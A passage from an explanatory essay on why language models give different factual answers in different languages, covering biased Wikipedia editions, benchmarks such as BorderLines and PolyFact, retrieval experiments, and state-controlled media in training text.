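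Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Editors may have compared the evidence, or one group may have copied the other's number. The articles in the winners' languages also started out longer and nearer to the average, so other editions may have been moving towards the winners' account. A program that reads only the current articles cannot tell these possibilities apart, although Wikipedia's public record of edits and discussions would often help a person do so.

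### What editors leave out

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a United Nations safe area guarded by Dutch peacekeepers. They killed about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys, and international courts have ruled that this was genocide. *Neutral or National Point of View?* (Rogers and Sendijarevic, 2012) compared the titles, contents lists, references and images of articles about these events in several Wikipedia editions. As Kharazian and colleagues summarise the research, Dutch editors focused on the "fall" of Srebrenica, English editors on the "massacre" that followed, and Bosnian editors described a genocide. An early Serbian version played down the killings.

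Much of the difference came from which facts editors selected. A fact-checker would pass the Dutch wording because the town did fall, but "fall" draws attention to the loss of a position and away from the murders. Rogers and Sendijarevic trace the Bosnian, Dutch and Serbian viewpoints to each edition's editors and the references they used. People from all these communities also edited the English article and kept contesting it, and Serbian editors often called it western. The Serbo-Croatian edition, which serves speakers of the closely related national varieties, tried to combine the Bosnian and Serbian accounts without taking a national side.

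Omissions are a particular problem for automatic checking. A checker that finds nothing in Wikipedia about a claim should return "Not Enough Info". For most of the past two decades, a checker that relied on the Russian article about Bessarabia would have found almost no support for an accurate statement about Soviet deportations. A developer who treated unsupported claims as suspect would then train the model to cast doubt on a true statement, even though nothing in the article contradicted it.

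### How a small group captured the Croatian edition

The Croatian edition went well beyond a national emphasis. Kharazian and her co-authors describe how a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. The clearest example is its article on Jasenovac, a camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians', a false balance that presented a discredited claim as one side of an open question.

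Nobody captured the Serbian edition, although it had a similar language, age and number of readers, and nationalist stories appealed to many people there too. To find out why, Kharazian and her co-authors interviewed 15 people, most of them editors of the two editions. One founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator and letting anyone who stayed for two appoint other administrators. As a result, editors with different politics shared control, and one of them described the community as about half liberal and half right-wing.

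In the Croatian edition, one man was for a time practically the only active editor who could appoint administrators. The leading group made decisions in private chats and gave friends powerful positions, including the job of detecting people who used several accounts. One of these friends later fabricated evidence. The group also used fake accounts to rig elections. The Serbian edition made vote rigging harder by requiring voters to have edited recently and to have had an account for at least three months. It also had written procedures for removing administrators who abused their role.

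The interviews took place after the capture had ended, and several participants had been on the losing side, so hindsight may have shaped their explanations. Comparing two editions can't prove which difference between them mattered most. Serbian has more native speakers than Croatian (7.3 million against 4.9 million), which gave its edition more potential editors. The early Serbian article on Srebrenica shows that an edition can be biased without being captured.

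Volunteers eventually led the effort to remove many of the administrators. The Wikimedia Foundation published a report on the affair in 2021. The independent expert who wrote it remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Interviewees said the atmosphere had since improved. But copies of the encyclopedia that researchers downloaded before 2020 still contain the old articles, and a developer could easily train a model on such a copy.

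### Telling capture from ordinary disagreement

A program that measures how much editions differ could not have distinguished the Croatian case from an ordinary national difference. The Romanian article on Posada also differs greatly from its Hungarian counterpart, yet nothing suggests that anyone has captured the Romanian edition. Better evidence came from Croatia, where several historians told the news outlet Balkan Insight in 2018 that they did not consider the edition reliable. Croatians were on both sides of the dispute, so a defence that accepted the Croatian edition as representative of its language community would have favoured the administrators over the Croatians they had blocked.

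Much of Wikipedia's governance is public, so a developer can look for similar signs in other editions by checking whether editors can remove an administrator, whether critics keep getting blocked, and whether objections on an article's discussion page ever change the text. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition, for example, have complained about abusive blocks, private decision-making and the rewriting of articles on the Armenian genocide. Kharazian and colleagues also mention reports of similar problems in the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

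Even a well-run edition may not represent everyone who speaks its language. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia, so the editors of the Chinese edition come mainly from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese communities abroad. A developer could not learn from that edition how people in mainland China see a dispute.

### Using several editions, or only the English one

When Wikipedia editions contradict each other, a developer has reason to look more closely, but not yet to call either one false. The cause may be a rounded figure, an old measurement, a different choice of sources or a real dispute, and someone who reads both languages can often tell which. Averaging the figures would make matters worse because it can produce a number that no source reports, such as 25,500 French casualties at Aspern-Essling if older French sources report 21,000 and Austrian sources report 30,000.

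Agreement between Wikipedia's language editions is most useful when they are unlikely to have copied each other, since copies add no evidence. It also counts for more when the claim is unwelcome to the editors who accept it. The French edition's statement that Austria won at Aspern-Essling is better evidence than the same statement in ten uninvolved editions, because French editors had a motive to dispute it. By the same reasoning, a claim that flatters a country and appears only in that country's edition deserves extra checking.

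Many developers will want to avoid these comparisons by using the English edition alone, but it lacks some information that other editions contain. It has more than 11 times the page views of the next largest edition, and its articles in Cappa's sample averaged 94.6 references, compared with 4.9 in Dutch. People from many countries edit it, which should make it harder for any one group to control. However, in *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the widespread assumption that English Wikipedia contains everything the other editions do. They note that only the Russian edition recorded a connection between Tim Cook, then head of Apple, and the war in Ukraine, so a checker limited to the English edition would have found no support for that claim.

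Wikipedia editors also treat the English edition as a reference, which makes agreement with it less informative. In a 2011 survey, 93% of Wikipedia's editors said they read the English edition, although English was a primary language for only 52%. Bilingual editors often consult it to decide what to include in their own editions. If a Romanian article matches the English one, that may be only because the Romanian editor consulted the English article.

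Checking more than one edition is practical. Wang and colleagues built a tool that shows facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions beside the English article. In a test with 21 people, readers answered factual questions faster and more accurately with the tool than with Wikipedia's ordinary language links. A defence could likewise search several editions before deciding that a claim lacks support.

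The English edition of Wikipedia is not always the most balanced. In its article on the Battle of Posada, the citations leaned towards Romania, while those in the Hungarian article favoured each side about equally, even though its editors came from one of the countries that fought. A developer who chose English as the neutral standard for this dispute would have missed the more balanced article.

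## Models that give different answers in different languages

When a model answers the same question differently in different languages, researchers call it cross-lingual inconsistency. Chatbot users usually see one answer in one language, whereas someone who reads both Romanian and Hungarian can compare what the two Wikipedia editions report about the Battle of Posada. Developers can partly train the inconsistency away, but whether they should depends on why the answers differ.

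### Three causes, and how to tell them apart

A model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models hundreds of factual questions in up to 42 languages, such as which species first made stone tools. On one set of 383 difficult questions in 12 languages, the model GLM-4.5-Air answered 9 correctly in every language, 172 in none, and 202 in only some. For each question, the researchers then switched off about 20 of a model's roughly 6,000 "experts" (blocks of parameters it uses selectively), choosing those that had carried more weight when it answered correctly. With these experts off, the models failed in over 40% of cases. This suggests that a model uses some of the same stored information across languages, and that it may not reach that information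 when asked in the "wrong" language.

Answers can also vary from run to run, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Bandarkar and colleagues found significantly more of this variation in languages with less training text. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in both Finnish and Greek. If someone asks once in each language, only one of the two answers will be right 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the model is equally accurate in both.

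Finally, the sources in the two languages may conflict, with each answer accurately reflecting what people have written in its language. Three tests help distinguish these causes.

| What the experimenter does | Result that identifies the cause |
|---|---|
| Asks the question many times in each language | The answers vary as much within a language as between languages, so the difference is chance |
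| Gives the model a document that states the fact | The answers now agree, so the model had failed to recall the fact in one language |
| Gives the model the same two contradictory documents every time and changes only the language of the question | The answer changes with the language, so the model is following different sources |

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran versions of the last two tests. They collected facts that appeared in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but not in the matching English ones, and wrote about 12,000 pairs of questions and answers. So that models couldn't answer from memory, they used only facts that were newer than a model's training data and questions that the model got wrong without documents. Each model then received the English article and its counterpart in random order, with the question in English or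 in the other language.

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger models did about equally well in both languages, while three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The researchers then added a contradictory version of the fact to the English article. All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question, and the average gap between languages was 55.7 points. The same thing happened when the researchers reversed the roles of the two articles, so that the original fact was in the English one. Given the same two articles each time, GPT-5.5 gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% of the time when asked in the other language.

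The planted contradictions involved details such as names, dates and numbers, so the result may not apply exactly to political disputes. The test is also harder to run on answers that a model gives from memory, because nobody can hold its training text fixed, so the evidence for those answers is indirect. If a model's answer is stable within each language and matches what most sources in that language report, the most likely explanation is that the sources conflict.

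### Facts that nobody disputes

Much of the inconsistency is unrelated to politics. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping in a different subject or object. It used a model to write every statement as a sentence in eight languages, which gave 20,000 sentences, and asked five models whether each was true or false. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged across the four types of false statement.

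| Model | True statements accepted: English | Korean | False statements rejected: English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 88% | 72% | 27% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79% | 76% | 75% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 22% | 68% | 77% |

In Korean, Llama called most statements true whether they were or not, while Qwen3 14B leaned heavily toward calling them false. The study counts unclear answers as errors, which lowers Qwen's figures somewhat. Gaps like these are too general to come from forgetting particular facts. A test with only true statements would make Llama look better in Korean than in English, and a test with only false ones would do the same for Qwen.

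Park and colleagues emphasise a gap of up to 28 points between languages, which matches the difference between German and Korean for Llama on one type of false statement. On the same type, Llama's difference between English and Korean is 47 points. Park and colleagues also define "false" a little loosely, treating an altered statement as false if Wikidata did not contain it. Wikidata is incomplete and may list a politician who was also a lawyer only as a politician, so some of the "false" statements may be true. This can't explain the gap between languages, because each statement had the same label in all eight languages.

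von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tested recall on a larger scale. Their collection has about 60,000 facts (58,807, to be exact) in 12 languages, each written as a multiple-choice question with four options. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was right 54.2% of the time in nine languages with plenty of training text, such as English, Arabic and Japanese. It was right 42.3% of the time in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, where guessing would give 25%.

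The model was right in all 12 languages on only 5.3% of the facts, but that is far more than the 0.03% or so expected if its successes in each language were independent. It tends to get the same facts right across languages, partly because some facts are easy in any language and probably also because it uses some of the same stored information for different languages. Von Rad and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity often contains the right answer before the model fails to express it in the language of the question.

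They then compared four ways of training the model to be more consistent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to answer without seeing any options.

| Training method | What it does | Right in all 12 languages | Right without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.3% | 47.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on the correct answer in each language | 8.7% | 50.5% |
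| DCO | Pulls the probabilities of the answers in different languages together | 11.8% | 47.1% |
| CM-Align | Uses the model's English behaviour as the teacher | 6.9% | 53.3% |
| A form of GRPO | Rewards each correct answer, with a bonus if all 12 are correct | 7.7% | 57.1% |

DCO did best on consistency but did not help the model recall answers unaided. The reward-based method helped most with unaided recall. On OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English, CM-Align produced the largest gain in unaided recall. Training can fix some failures of recall, but even in the best result the model is still inconsistent, or consistently wrong, on most of the facts.

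### Measuring how far answers differ

If a model answers a question only once in each language, any difference between the answers could be due to chance. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) therefore asked four models each question in six languages, ten times at each of two levels of randomness. Some questions had several acceptable answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Manev used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare how often each answer came up in each language.

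Suppose a model asked in English about such a person answers "German" eight times out of ten and "American" twice, and gives each answer five times when asked in Bulgarian. Call the English proportions P (0.8 and 0.2) and the Bulgarian ones Q (0.5 and 0.5). Their average, M, is 0.65 and 0.35. The measure works out how far P and Q each are from M:

distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The sums run over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and, with these logarithms, 1 if the two languages have no answer in common. Here it is about 0.27.

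Manev's averages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. They were much higher for questions about occupation (0.41) and city of origin (0.40) than for questions about capital cities (0.13). This is what one would expect if much of the difference came from questions with more than one defensible answer.

Small samples produce some distance by chance. If a model were equally likely to give either of two answers, two batches of ten answers in the same language would be about 0.15 apart on average. The distance is smaller for questions the model almost always answers the same way. To interpret a distance between languages, one has to compare it with the distance between repeated batches in a single language.

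Manev then tried to make Google's Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant population. This moved the English answers towards the target in eight of nine comparisons, and Manev judged it the best method overall. Adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity also worked in eight of nine comparisons, but its success depended heavily on the settings. A sentence in the prompt could bring out the other answers, so the model must already have been able to give them in English. In these cases, the differences between languages came partly from which answer the model selected.

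Each of Manev's training pairs contrasted an answer preferred in English with one preferred in the target language. Neither answer had to be wrong, and the experiment did not try to make the answers more accurate. The same methods could move Russian answers about Crimea towards the English ones, or the reverse.

### Separating errors from cultural differences

Before correcting an inconsistency, a developer would want to know whether one of the answers is wrong. In *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025) built a system called MIND to sort such cases before they reach a user. They developed it for the documents behind Rosie, a chatbot about maternal and infant health that draws on separately written English and Spanish collections.

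MIND first groups passages in both languages by topic, and a person discards the irrelevant topics. A language model then reads an English passage and writes yes-or-no questions answerable from it. For each question, MIND searches the Spanish collection for relevant passages and produces one answer from the English passage and another from the Spanish ones. A language model then assigns one of four labels: no discrepancy, contradiction, cultural discrepancy or not enough information. A person reviews the flagged discrepancies.

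In this scheme, a contradiction is a pair of statements that are extremely unlikely to both be true. A cultural discrepancy arises when statements come from different cultural frameworks, including different practices, policies and institutional norms. For example, one passage says that most women give birth at home, usually with a grandmother's help, and another says that doctors encourage most women to have Caesareans. Both can be true because the first describes Afghanistan and the second Burma, so naming the country in each passage removes the conflict.

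The example of a contradiction is less clear. One passage says that women using a contraceptive injection were three times as likely to have a blood clot as women using a hormonal coil. The other lists the injection among methods that are safe immediately after giving birth. Doctors may still consider a method safe despite a threefold increase in a very small risk, so both passages could be correct. A developer who deleted either would remove useful information.

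Calling a claim "cultural" can also hide an error. If grandmothers usually deliver babies in a culture, that is a fact about the culture, but whether those births are as safe as hospital births is a medical question with the same kinds of evidence everywhere. A passage may contain both kinds of claim, which someone then has to separate.

Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues report that MIND reliably found inconsistencies in all their collections, including paired English and German Wikipedia articles. One of their test sets may make it look easier than it is to tell factual contradictions from cultural discrepancies. Its factual contradictions come from FEVER and cover topics like whether *Beautiful* is a film or a robot, while its cultural discrepancies come from a database of ethnographic records and cover topics like who makes pottery. A model could often choose the right label from the subject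 alone. MIND also generates its questions from the larger collection, which for Rosie is the English one. It would never generate a question from a false claim that appears only in Spanish, so a developer would have to run the process again starting from the Spanish collection.

### The BorderLines test

Territorial disputes show how models answer when no correction is available. Li and colleagues built a test called BorderLines from 251 territories on a Wikipedia list of disputed territories. Its questions, which later papers count as 720, ask which country a territory belongs to, in English and in the main language of each claimant. A model has to choose one of the claimants, and Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to avoid saying "Unknown". Wikipedia's list names a single controlling country for 161 of the territories, and the other 90 have no single controller.

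The test has three main scores. All of them count 100 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, and then take averages.

- **Agreement with the knowledge base** compares the model's English answer with the controller in Wikipedia's list.
- **Consistency** compares the model's answers in every pair of languages, without asking whether they are right.
- **Geopolitical bias** measures whether the model names the listed controller more often in that country's own language than in the other claimants' languages.

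Morocco claims Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. If a model says the city belongs to Spain when asked in English and Spanish, but to Morocco when asked in Arabic, the consistency score is 33.3 because one of the three pairs of answers matches.

The bias score needs many territories. GPT-4 agreed with Wikipedia's list 76.9% of the time when the question was in the controlling country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. The score divides the difference by the second figure:

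bias = (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 0.217, or 21.7%

The paper gives 21.6, presumably because it used unrounded figures. Dividing this way makes the score sensitive to how weak a model is outside the controller's language. For example, a 13.7-point gap between 40% and 26.3% would give a bias of 52%.

A score of zero does not mean that a model is neutral. A model that named the listed controller in every language would show no bias, perfect consistency and full agreement with Wikipedia, yet it would have taken a side in all 161 disputes. Asked about the Golan Heights, which Israel has controlled for decades and most countries regard as Syrian, GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, though it added that other countries recognise Syria's claim. The answers were consistent, but someone who takes "belongs" to mean legal title would call both wrong.

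When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper and follow a territory's internationally recognised status, its bias score fell from 21.6 to 10.2, and it answered "Ukraine" about Crimea in both Russian and Ukrainian. Telling it to answer as a citizen of a claimant country raised the bias score to 33.8. But for territories with no single controller, the peacekeeper instruction lowered the consistency score from 65.6 to 56.3, perhaps because there was no clear international position for the model to follow.

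### Adding documents from several sides

Retrieval might reduce these differences. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* tested this by adding ten Wikipedia passages to each BorderLines question and varying their language. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Passages supplied | Agreement with Wikipedia's list | Consistency | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
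| In the language of the question | 81.4 | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| In English only | 81.4 | 90.1 | 10.9 |
| In English and all the claimants' languages | 80.1 | 85.2 | 2.4 |

Giving GPT-4o passages in the language of the question made it less consistent, as one would expect if the Wikipedia editions differ. Giving it only English passages made it the most consistent, because it then received similar passages whatever the language of the question. A developer who looked only at consistency would choose this option and give every user the English edition's account. Searching all the relevant languages brought the bias close to zero but slightly reduced agreement with Wikipedia's list.

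The researchers also gave models only passages in a different language from the question. For GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, the bias score turned negative, meaning they named the controller less often when asked in the controller's language than when asked in the others. The documents had influenced the answers more than the language of the question had. This fits *Where's Waldo?*, in which models preferred documents in the user's language but used others when only those contained an answer.

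Models sometimes gave different answers in different languages even when they had the same documents. Six governments claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. When the search covered only English articles, it returned the same neutral passage about the islands for questions in every language. GPT-4o still concluded that Vietnam's claims were "well-established" when asked in Vietnamese, but when asked in Chinese, it described the islands as part of China's Hainan province and chose China.

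In October 2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* repeated the experiment with state media, which here included both independent public broadcasters and state-controlled outlets. In one version, the search for a question in Russian returned only articles from Russian outlets. In the other, the search covered all the claimants' outlets for every question. Combining the outlets made all four models more consistent and less biased than using one country's outlets at a time, but it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia's list.

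The answers diverged most when models read the articles that each country publishes in English for foreign readers. With these articles, Llama and Command-R had bias scores above 100%, which means they named the listed controller more than twice as often in its own language as in the other claimants' languages. The articles may be more one-sided than those for domestic readers, or the models may be more easily swayed by English text. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

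Mixing sources does not guarantee balance either. The search returns the articles closest to the question, whichever country they come from. In the study's sample of English-language articles, 215,984 came from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. If one side's articles fill most of the results in every language, the answers will be consistent because every user gets that side's account.

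The models in both experiments (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1) date from 2024, so the exact scores should not be applied to current models. The state media study kept these models to make its results comparable with the earlier ones. But the tendency to follow documents in the user's language has clearly persisted, since GPT-5.5 showed it strongly in *Where's Waldo?*.

### What consistency training does to a disputed claim

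Training for consistency makes sense when a model can name the inventor of a device in English but not in Swahili, because every user wants the same answer and reference sources agree on it. The same procedure will also run on a disputed question about Crimea, and it has no step that alerts the developer to the dispute.

Each method would settle the dispute differently. The reward in *PolyFact* depends on a list of correct options, so whoever writes "Russia" or "Ukraine" in that list decides what the model will answer in all 12 languages. CM-Align would teach the model to answer in Russian and Ukrainian as it already does in English. A method that makes the answers more alike could favour the one the model already gives most confidently, which may depend on how much text each side has published. In every case, the developer's records would show improved consistency, and users would not learn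 that the model had once answered differently.

Ki and colleagues used such training on three small models and reduced the gaps between languages when documents conflicted from 59–63 points to 0.3–4.3 points. They acknowledge that the method requires knowing which answer to train for. They knew because they had planted the false answer themselves. A developer who used the method on Crimea would have to choose which country's answer to train for, and the training would probably work equally well for either.

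Making a model more consistent across languages can also spread its mistakes. When von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo-2 with DCO, the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, but the share it got wrong in all 12 also rose, from 1.5% to 4.1%. After this training, a user who checks a doubtful answer by asking again in another language would find these errors harder to notice. A defence that treats agreement between languages as a sign of truth would have the same problem, because the answers all come from one model and are not independent.

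Scoring against Wikipedia doesn't solve this for disputed territories. Both retrieval papers call agreement with Wikipedia's list "factuality". By that measure, Wikipedia passages improved the models' answers in seven of eight settings, while state media made them worse in eight of 16 and better in only two. Wikipedia supplied both the passages and the answer key in the more successful experiment, so some of its advantage was built in, though state media may well have misled the models. The answer key is also less settled than the word "factuality" suggests. Li and colleagues compared versions of the list from August 2021 and May 2023 and found that 21 of the 181 territories in both had changed between "Unknown" and a named controller, so a model's score on those territories could have changed even if its answers had not. Wikipedia editors made each of these changes deliberately, with reasons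 and citations.

It would be safer for developers to find out why a model's answers differ between languages before training it to answer consistently. If repeating the questions shows that the difference is due to chance, or if giving the model an undisputed document removes it, training for consistency carries little risk. If the answers are stable and follow different sources, someone who reads both languages should check those sources first. This would take far more work than training on every inconsistency, and small language communities would probably wait longest for someone to check their sources.

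Ki and colleagues argue that when nothing available can resolve a conflict, a model should tell users about the conflict in whichever language they ask. A model could say in Russian, Ukrainian and English that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and that the UN General Assembly has affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. That answer would be accurate and the same for everyone, but BorderLines cannot credit it because the model must pick one country.

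## State-controlled media and filters aimed at one language

If a model follows the sources in the user's language, anyone who can publish large amounts of text in that language has some influence over its answers. Governments are well placed to do this because many run news outlets that publish constantly, are free to read and let crawlers (programs that copy web pages for search engines and training collections) copy everything. A government controls the editorial line of these state-controlled media, unlike that of independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. A developer can block these outlets or remove text on sensitive subjects from a whole language, and one European developer has done both with Russian.

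### Chinese state media in training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues trace how a government's control of the press influences models it doesn't regulate. They began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for this "state-coordinated media", as they call it, in CulturaX, a free training collection with about 190 million Chinese documents. Two documents matched if they shared so many five-word sequences that probably one had copied the other or both had copied a third.

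About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them. A foreign newspaper that quotes an official statement at length could also match, so a match doesn't show that a page supports the government.

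The 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but it includes copies of state text from anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia share includes only pages from Wikipedia's own site. In a fairer comparison, the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state text and still found 12 times as many matches for the state text.

Companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so the second study tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for traces of the state text. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of that text and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the training data, though perhaps from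 one of the many sites that copy them.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and her co-authors took Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents. They asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics, and another model judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also raised this share, but by less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The versions trained on 64,000 documents answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" as follows.

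| Extra training text | Answer in Chinese, summarised |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| General web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party's leadership |
| State-controlled news without a script | No, China has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model. Llama 2 saw the Chinese articles last, and recent training text tends to influence models more. A company would mix such articles into a far larger collection from the start. The researchers therefore asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, which were translated to hide the original language. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, about the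 rate expected by chance, on other questions. With a model as the judge, the figures ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

These comparisons have no neutral baseline, so when the Chinese answer is more favourable than the English one, the Chinese answer may be too favourable or the English one too critical. Patriotic writing by ordinary people could also produce some of the difference.

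### The comparison of 37 countries

If state control of the press is the cause, other countries should show the same pattern. For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Norway. They asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The lower a country's score on the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

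The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more positive in those languages. It remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. But the study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, in how much people write online and in what it is safe to write. Fear of arrest may keep criticism off the web even if state newspapers contribute hardly any text, and the study cannot separate the effect of this self-censorship from that of state media. Russia is not among the 37 countries, presumably because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

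Waight and her co-authors say that no single study is decisive, but that state control best explains the results of all six. The case is strongest for China, where they found state-controlled text in the training data and showed by experiment how it can affect a model. They ran the main tests between November 2023 and February 2025 on models released by 2024, but replicated the memorisation, bilingual and 37-country results with newer models before publication. On the project's website, they disclose several ties to AI companies, including grants for unrelated work and an author who joined Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper.

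None of the six studies measured whether an answer was false. Whether China is a democracy depends partly on what "democracy" means, and a fact-checker might find no false sentence in a very flattering account of the National People's Congress. A defence that looks only for false claims would miss most of the influence these studies describe. Removing all text written to a government's script would also remove correct public health advice, because health agencies repeat the same wording on many pages so that everyone gets the same guidance. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, Waight and her co-authors found signs that these agencies influence models in the same way.

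### How much of each language comes from state media

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, whose retrieval experiment with state media appeared in the previous section, also counts how many pages in large training collections come from state media websites. State media's share of the pages in a language depends mostly on how much else people have written in that language.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
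|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Roughly one Uyghur page in ten comes from a state-controlled outlet. Russian and Chinese have many more such pages, but they also have much more other text, so state media as a whole makes up only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% in the *Nature* paper. The two figures come from different collections and lists of outlets, but the first is expected to be lower because it covers only the outlets' own sites, while the *Nature* figure includes copies elsewhere.

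A developer who blocked every state outlet would remove nearly a fifth of the web pages in Uyghur, which already has few. Keeping those pages would give a few governments a lot of influence over what the model learns in Uyghur. The same rule would remove the work of independent public broadcasters in Māori or Nynorsk, which may be some of the best-edited text available.

In the audit's English data, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. In 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold because their publishers told crawlers not to collect them, which most controlled outlets did not do.

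It would be easy to conclude that propaganda has flooded English training text, but state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the figures shows what changed:

controlled outlets: 0.39 × 0.36% ≈ 0.14% of all pages in 2013, and 0.93 × 0.19% ≈ 0.18% in 2025

independent outlets: 0.61 × 0.36% ≈ 0.22% of all pages in 2013, and 0.07 × 0.19% ≈ 0.01% in 2025

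State-controlled outlets supply only slightly more of the English web than before, while independent public broadcasters have almost vanished from it. Both make up a tiny share of it, though their share of news pages alone would be larger. To get the broadcasters' articles back, a developer would have to reach agreements with them, because a blocklist can only remove sources.

### When the label itself changes

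The audit takes its labels from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control every year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The audit applies the 2025 labels to every year, so even a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled. This change reclassified 58.3% of the American state media pages in English. With the 2022 labels, the rise in English would have been from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on using the 2025 labels.

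Such a change matters more to a developer who uses the database as a blocklist. Radio Free Asia long ran a Uyghur service that reported on the mass detention of Uyghurs in China, and a rule that blocks controlled outlets would now treat it like the Chinese outlets that denied those reports. The label reflects who controls an outlet at a given time, and the researchers say they do not judge whether the outlet is truthful. They also count Al Jazeera and the state broadcasters of Singapore and South Africa as controlled, and few developers would want to delete all of these as misinformation.

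### TildeOpen's two filters

In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde describe an open-weight model for 34 European languages, trained partly with European Union funding. They wanted it to work well in languages such as Latvian and Estonian, which larger models often handle badly. Their training text went through two political filters.

The first is a blocklist that applies to every language. It covers spam, pornography, outlets under EU sanctions, and known sources of disinformation, including the Pravda network. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and its General Court upheld the ban that July. National regulators have since restricted more sites, and the team used the list kept by Latvia's media council.

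Bergmanis and colleagues call compliance with these restrictions a legal obligation and not "an editorial choice". That holds only if the ban covers training. They describe a ban on broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it isn't obvious that training a model on an article counts as distributing it. The blocklist also includes sites that people chose, some taken from public lists and others added by the team.

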